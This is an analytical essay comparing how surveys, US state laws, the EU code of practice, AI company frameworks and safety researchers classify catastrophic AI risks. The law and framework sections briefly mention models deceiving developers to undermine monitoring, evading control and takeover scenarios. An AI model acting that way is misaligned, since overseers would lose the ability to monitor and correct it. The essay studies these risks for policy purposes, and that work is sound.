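The word "similarly" causes a further problem, because respondents have to judge how bad disempowerment would be. Suppose two researchers make the same forecast, with a 2% chance of extinction and a 6% chance that humans live on in comfort but without power. One thinks permanent powerlessness is about as severe as extinction and answers 8%, while the other thinks it is much less severe and answers 2%.

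It wouldn't be enough to ask about each end state separately and publish the two medians. Here are three imaginary researchers, with disempowerment covering only futures in which humans survive:

| Researcher | Extinction | Disempowerment | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Second | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Third | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| **Median** | **1%** | **1%** | **6%** |

The separate medians make the total risk look like 2%, but the median for the combined outcome is 6%. The combined median doesn't show that the first two researchers agree on the total but disagree about how likely each outcome is. To show both facts, a survey has to collect both probabilities from each person and publish the pairs. Publishing only a combined median calculated from the pairs would still show the first fact.

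Summaries of several surveys can further blur the distinction between end states. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* reports that the median members of several expert groups put the risk of "human extinction or similar disempowerment" at, for example, 0.4% to 5%. The lower figure may come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest in which accomplished forecasters put the risk of extinction alone at 0.38%. If so, some of the gap between 0.4% and 5% could be due to differences between the questions rather than between the experts.

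Surveys can also ask about events that someone could check. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and of one that size directly caused by AI. The panel also estimated the chance that some of the ten largest economies become authoritarian. These questions separate deaths from political power, as a classification by end state would. However, the outcomes may not be permanent, since humanity could recover from the loss of a tenth of its population and an authoritarian government can fall.

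### Fifty casualties and a named mechanism

The experts in the Delphi study thought that general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies were most responsible for addressing these risks. Lawmakers' rules for those developers sort risks largely by mechanism.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" has to pass two tests. First, a single incident must be foreseeably capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Second, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

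- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A virus that killed 60 people and one that killed everybody would both meet the definition. None of the law's definitions mentions extinction, permanence or recovery. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would probably fail the first test, since there might be no single incident, and it could fail the second if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a federal government that used AI to entrench itself by legal means would fall outside it, however long it lasted.

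The law sets a lower bar for the "critical safety incidents" that developers have to report, and it defines two kinds almost entirely by their mechanism. A loss of control counts if it causes even one injury. If a model deceives its developer to undermine monitoring, that counts even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

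New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same two tests, numbers and three mechanisms, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

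Legislators in both states arrived at the figure of 50 people by halving an earlier number, and it has no deeper basis in a theory of catastrophe. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* gives 100 or more for New York's original bill. The top level in the Delphi study is a million deaths, 20,000 times the current figure, though the study and the laws both use the word "catastrophic".

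### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the legal duties it covers under the EU's AI Act are compulsory. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, although the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that signing it isn't conclusive proof. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office would start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August.

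The code has two overlapping lists. The first contains four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These are roughly mechanisms. The second list covers what might be harmed, which ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI, summarizes as public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Developers use it to look for risks that are not on the first list.

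Unlike the American laws, the code doesn't define these risks by a number of deaths. Companies describe scenarios for each risk, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and compare the results with acceptance criteria they set themselves before deciding whether to go ahead with the model. One of the code's appendices lists being difficult or impossible to reverse among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. The code therefore treats irreversibility as a property that any risk might have and doesn't create a separate class for irreversible outcomes.

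An assessment under the code could therefore cover a permanent dictatorship, as an irreversible threat to fundamental rights, but only if the company thought of it.

"Loss of control" usually isn't an end state on these lists. The phrase appears in SB 53, the European code and several companies' policies, but Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* points out that they share no definition policymakers could act on. Under California's law, a model that escaped its developer's control for an afternoon and did $2 billion of damage would have caused a catastrophe even if engineers shut it down that evening. That would not count as disempowerment, which requires that people can never regain control.

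### Capabilities come before pathways

SB 53 also influences how companies sort risks. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework explaining the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A capability is an even earlier stage than a pathway, because a model that could help design a virus might go years without anyone asking it to.

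The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One criterion for tracking a capability is that the harm would be either instantaneous or irremediable. This is close to a test of whether society can recover, but a sudden disaster from which society later recovers also meets it.

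The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also takes an exploratory approach to models that might reason about how to undermine human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and on AI that can do AI research. Its first version, in 2023, described catastrophic risks as those causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, almost the same figures that OpenAI later adopted. None of the three companies uses extinction, disempowerment or lock-in as a category.

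A practical reason for this is that a company can already test whether a model gives useful advice about growing a pathogen, but it has no comparable test for whether a dictatorship would last ten thousand years, and a regulator couldn't check the answer. This doesn't settle whether such choices misdirect effort.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, also sorts risks mainly by cause, even though it has no thresholds to enforce. It divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, much as Grey and Segerie do. It puts loss of control under malfunctions and defines it partly by how hard it would be for people to regain control. That definition comes closer to describing an end state than anything in the other documents except the AI Impacts surveys.

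The table compares what each document sorts by, how much harm it requires and where permanent outcomes appear.

| Document | Sorts mainly by | Harm that counts | Permanent end states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues | 24 risks, mostly causes, crossed with five levels of severity | Top level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion | Only as examples within the top level |
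| 2023 survey by AI Impacts | End state | No figure | Extinction and similar disempowerment, combined |
| Panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | Deaths, financial losses and political change, in separate questions | More than 10% of the world's population for a major catastrophe | None |
| California's SB 53 | Mechanism and amount of damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | None |
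| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mechanism and amount of damage | Same as California | None |
| EU code of practice | Mechanism, with a second list of what is harmed | No fixed number of deaths | No class, but irreversibility can contribute to a risk |
| Anthropic's policy | Capability | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars (2023 version) | None |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Capability | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No class, but irremediable harm is one criterion |
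| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Capability | Severe harm | None |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Cause | No figure | Loss of control, as a kind of malfunction |

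## Does sorting by outcome draw attention away from causes that could be prevented?

Lawmakers and companies have practical reasons to sort AI risks by mechanism or capability instead of end state. Some researchers who study disasters also worry that focusing on end states will lead people to overlook the ordinary weaknesses that let a catastrophe happen, such as a fragile power grid or an understaffed regulator. If they are right, sorting by end state could make catastrophe more likely, even if every future is sorted correctly.

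### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from disaster studies:

$$\text{existential risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}$$

With an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking, the vulnerability is buildings that collapse, and the exposure is the location of those buildings in an earthquake zone. Nobody could fill in real numbers for humanity as a whole, but the formula implies that halving any one factor halves the risk, so stronger buildings help even though nobody can prevent earthquakes. It also implies that a small shock can ruin a society that is vulnerable enough.

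Liu and colleagues think research on existential risk has concentrated on hazards that could destroy humanity on their own. They want more attention paid to slower, less dramatic routes to catastrophe, and they sort the weaknesses behind these partly by how people are to blame for them. Some weaknesses come from failing to act. For example, humanity has the technology to deflect asteroids but no working defence. Others come from carelessness, such as building the world's computers around chips with the same security flaws. A few are deliberate, as when an intelligence agency finds a flaw in critical software and keeps it secret to use against rivals.

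In the case of AI, they accept that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be disastrous, but argue that much less capable systems could be too. AI surveillance might stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal where a rival hides its nuclear weapons and so make a first strike more tempting. Unemployment and automated propaganda wouldn't end civilization, but they could leave countries too distrustful to cooperate against a threat that would.

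The most worrying part of the argument is that, after paying for a successful technical fix, a government may decide that it has dealt with the problem. Liu and colleagues call the result "symbolic" safety. Suppose the total risk is 10%, of which 3 percentage points come from misaligned superintelligence and 7 from slower breakdowns. Solving alignment would reduce the total to 7%. But if everyone then relaxed and the risk of a slow breakdown rose by half, the total would be 10.5%, higher than before.

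In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make the related complaint that people in AI research often describe the field's purpose as preventing catastrophes from future systems, which marginalizes work on bias, privacy, misinformation and the concentration of power. This affects who gets funding and which experts politicians listen to. They would count any project that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, and judge each one on its merits.

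### Are end states to blame?

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers have studied too few of the pathways to the outcomes Bostrom says we should avoid, but they have little objection to his definition of those outcomes. Their own argument relies on it, since they say a slow collapse should be taken as seriously as a nuclear war because both could lead to the same outcome. Focusing on the outcome can hide undramatic pathways, but it can also reveal them, as it did when Kulveit and colleagues asked how people might lose their influence without any disaster.

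The objection that sorting by outcome draws attention away from preventable causes is stronger against Bostrom's grid, which puts every existential risk in one box and so does little to distinguish them. Dividing the box into extinction, disempowerment and lock-in only partly solves this, because none of those categories identifies something somebody could fix, such as a power grid or a regulator.

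The complaint about AI safety applies to some end-state schemes more than others. Private concentration of power is on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's list of neglected topics, but anyone who treats lock-in as a class of catastrophe has a reason to study it. Biased hiring software harms people now, but sorting by end state gives no reason to study it unless it contributes to some permanent loss. A government that used end states as its only guide to AI policy would therefore neglect real harm, though end states can still help people think about permanent catastrophes.

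Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, knowing the city would remain unsafe. Liu and colleagues use this example to show that people often accept exposure to danger to keep things they value more than safety, such as their history or their homes.

### One safeguard for several causes

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a global catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that breaks down, a way for the damage to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit it. If an asteroid hits Earth, for example, the critical system is the food supply, the damage spreads through dust that blocks sunlight, and the failure might be that nobody could deflect the asteroid.

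They applied the first two parts to eight scenarios, including weaponized AI. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars have almost nothing in common as causes, but all three could darken the sky and cause mass starvation. A way of producing food with little sunlight would help after any of them, but someone who studied each cause separately might never think it worth funding.

Suppose the chance of such a darkening this century is 0.01% from asteroids, 0.1% from volcanoes and 1% from nuclear war. An emergency food programme that prevented famine in half of these cases would reduce the 1.11% total chance of famine by about 0.56 percentage points, while a perfect asteroid defence would reduce it by 0.01. However, a disarmament treaty that halved the chance of nuclear war would do nearly as much as the food programme, and would also prevent the deaths from the bombs themselves.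 Avin and colleagues warn that a safeguard doesn't deserve priority just because it works against several risks, since its cost and effectiveness matter too.

Sorting by consequence works less well for pandemics. One pandemic might start when a virus jumps from animals to people and spread because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, while another might start with a laboratory accident. Hospitals would need much the same equipment for both, but hiring more vets could help prevent only the first, and better laboratory training only the second.

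Famine in these examples comes between the original causes and the end states, where several pathways meet before they divide again into recovery, collapse or extinction. For AI, theft of a powerful model might be a similar meeting point. A careless employee, a bribe or a foreign spy could each lead to it, and what happens next depends on who has the model. The causes before such a point can be ordinary. Avin and colleagues describe how, before the Fukushima nuclear accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also had to promote it. A government could easily make the same mistake by having its AI regulator promote the AI industry.

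### Working backwards from a loss

Some safety engineers start from outcomes on purpose. System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats accidents as failures of control, in which the people or machines responsible for keeping a system within safe limits don't manage to. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to AI. In their example, an intelligence agency gives an AI agent the job of reading suspected terrorists' group chats and flagging any plans for a bombing. The analysis has four steps:

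1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to the loss, here a bomb threat that nobody has identified.
2. **Map who controls what.** Human staff read samples of the chats, both flagged and unflagged, and compare the agent's flags with intelligence from other sources. They can change its instructions, adjust the terms it looks for or take it out of service.
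3. **List the unsafe control actions.** Staff might leave a failing agent running, change one that was working well, step in too late, or put an agent back into service before it is safe.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** Staff might depend on the agent so heavily that they go on using it despite its mistakes. They might miscalculate its error rate. Or a slow approval process might hold up an update while the plotters switch to new code words.

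The analysis starts with an explosion and ends with a weakness in an approval process, the kind of dull problem that Liu and colleagues want people to notice.

It also leads to questions that staff could answer with arithmetic. Suppose the agent has missed three chats about bombings, and staff read a random 1% of the unflagged chats. Their chance of seeing at least one of the three is $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 63% of the unflagged chats, and the agent would then serve little purpose. Comparing its flags with other intelligence is therefore likely to be a more important check than reading random chats.

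Barrett and colleagues present their results in two tables. One runs from effects to causes and is for people responsible for a particular system, who would otherwise face an unmanageable number of possible causes. The other runs from causes to effects, and they expect it to interest people who work on AI governance, because a rule about one property of AI might prevent several kinds of failure. Chin similarly distinguishes a risk's general attributes, which suggest broad safeguards, from its pathways, which suggest specific ones.

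STPA has a weakness that supports part of the critics' charge. Analysts look only for the causes of losses on their list. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a loss occurs when somebody disregards or violates a stakeholder's value, so the list depends on who counts as a stakeholder. In the chat example, the only listed loss is the explosion. Staff also try to limit false alarms, but nobody asks how a government might use the same agent against its critics, a question that someone worried about lock-in would probably put first.

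The method is also harder to use for permanent, worldwide outcomes. Barrett and colleagues worked out only a simple case, in which humans control a single system. They haven't yet dealt fully with groups of AI agents or with systems that have no single controller, and an economy that gradually stops needing people is an example of both. Their framework doesn't address alignment, and they say it is an open question whether it would work for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Still, if nobody can draw a control structure that would work for a system, it would be useful to learn that before anyone builds it.

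No method can work backwards from a loss that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, including their causes and what might have stopped them, while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. The proposal follows a US programme that asks insurers what they would lose if a radioactive car bomb exploded on a particular street corner in Atlanta on a particular morning. An underwriter couldn't make such an estimate from a one-word end state such as "extinction". A list of known causes would also be inadequate, because it comes from past experience and leaves out whatever hasn't happened yet.

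### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the destruction of humanity and ask how it could fail to happen. The argument they examine has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways:

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
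- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that different survival stories call for different responses. Someone counting on a ban should work on treaties and ways to detect secret projects, while someone counting on AI having good goals should work on alignment. The fourth story calls for monitoring and reliable ways to shut systems down. The first leaves much less to do, since nobody can change whether the laws of nature allow powerful AI.

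This scheme starts from an outcome, but its classes are mostly places to intervene. It also leads to a different calculation from adding up the pathways to an end state. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failing, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. With invented chances of success of 10%, 20%, 50% and 50%, the risk is

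$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 18\%$$

Raising the chance of a successful ban from 20% to 40% would reduce the risk to 13.5%. Raising the chance of successful detection from 50% to 70% would reduce it to 10.8%. Better detection reduces the risk more because it cuts the chance that detection fails by two fifths, while the first change cuts the chance that a ban fails by a quarter. This assumes that the protections don't affect each other. In practice, a ban might delay powerful AI long enough for researchers to get better at alignment, and then work on the ban would reduce the risk more than the calculation suggests.

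The choice of end state still affects what people can find with such a scheme. If an AI system kept humans as pets because its goals included keeping some alive, humanity would have survived, and the case would seem to belong to the third story. People who count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe would need to start from a different outcome, and some of the protections might not prevent it.

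### Do stories about extinction crowd out other worries?

The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first sampled 3,000 people in the United States, the second 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 people in the United States.

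Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

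The existential headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's views of *immediate* risks, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some effects will look real by chance, so the last column gives p-values that they adjusted for this. Values below 0.05 are usually considered significant.

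| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
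| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would have less impact, but the result just missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it, and people in every group rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones. The paper's title claims slightly more than these results support, but the results clearly count against the view that a few frightening headlines make the public stop caring about bias or job losses.

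*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and concludes from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments don't support so strong a conclusion. Participants could rate every risk as highly as they liked, whereas a foundation with $10 million to spend can't give all of it to two causes, even if its staff are equally worried about both. Hoes and Gilardi also measured ordinary people's opinions shortly after they read a few headlines, while the critics are mainly concerned with what researchers, funders and officials do over many years.

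The experiments also compared different subjects rather than different ways of sorting. Coverage of either existential risk or immediate harms can discuss causes or ignore them. A better test would show all grant-makers the same set of AI risks, grouped by end state for half of the grant-makers and by cause for the rest, and ask each to divide a fixed budget. If those who saw the risks grouped by end state spent less on things like network security or safety inspectors, the critics would have direct evidence.

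Starting from extinction hasn't drawn attention away from institutions in at least one research agenda. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Many of the questions are mundane, such as how governments could keep track of specialized chips, how companies should protect their models from theft, and what can be learned from earlier partnerships between government and industry. But one agenda can't show what the whole field neglects, and people who want to halt AI development have little reason to ask how to make hiring software fairer.

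Talking about extinction may not keep people engaged for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns centred on existential risk had not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners might do better to talk about these effects, even if they aim to prevent extinction.

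### Which decisions depend on the end state?

Many precautions against AI catastrophes work before the paths to different end states divide, so knowing the end state wouldn't change the decision to take them. For example, a company that stops thieves from copying a dangerous model makes an engineered pandemic less likely, and perhaps a coup as well. Separating the regulator from the industry it supervises, or checking that engineers can really shut a system down, also makes sense whichever end state would have followed.

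The value of preparing for recovery depends on the outcome. Stores of seeds, tools and printed manuals could be invaluable after a collapse, but they would be no use if everyone were dead, and they wouldn't remove a dictator. Well-supplied refuges might keep some people alive through a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone, but they would be much less useful against an AI system searching for survivors. Someone who expects gradual disempowerment would do better to pay for hospitals and power stations to practise running without AI. The safeguards against suffering that Sotala and Gloor propose make sense mainly to people who think astronomical suffering is a realistic danger.

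End states matter most when a precaution makes one of them less likely and another more likely. Suppose worldwide AI surveillance would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, by catching people making biological weapons, but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 2 points. Someone who looked only at extinction would support it, while someone who added up all existential catastrophes would oppose it because their total probability rises by 1 point. But the surveillance would still be worthwhile if the dictatorship lost less than half as much value as extinction. Listing "misuse" as the cause wouldn't distinguish the two risks, because both the weapon makers and the dictator would be misusing technology.

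Barnett and Scher compare four broad strategies in a similar way. In the first, countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use it. In the second, the US government races to control advanced AI worldwide. In the third, governments largely leave companies alone, and in the fourth, countries hold back each other's progress by threatening sabotage. These are their ratings of the risks:

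| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, the choice doesn't depend on which outcome someone fears most, because no strategy is rated better than the halt in any column. That is less surprising given that Barnett and Scher favour a halt, though they acknowledge it would be difficult to bring about. If a halt proved impossible, the choice would be between threats of sabotage and light regulation, because sabotage is rated at least as good as the national project in every column. Sabotage and light regulation have the same rating for lock-in, so a fear of lock-in doesn't help to choose between them. Sabotage is rated better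 for avoiding loss of control and misuse, but worse for avoiding war. A government that cared only about preventing extinction would still have to work out whether an AI takeover, an engineered virus or a war was most likely to cause it.
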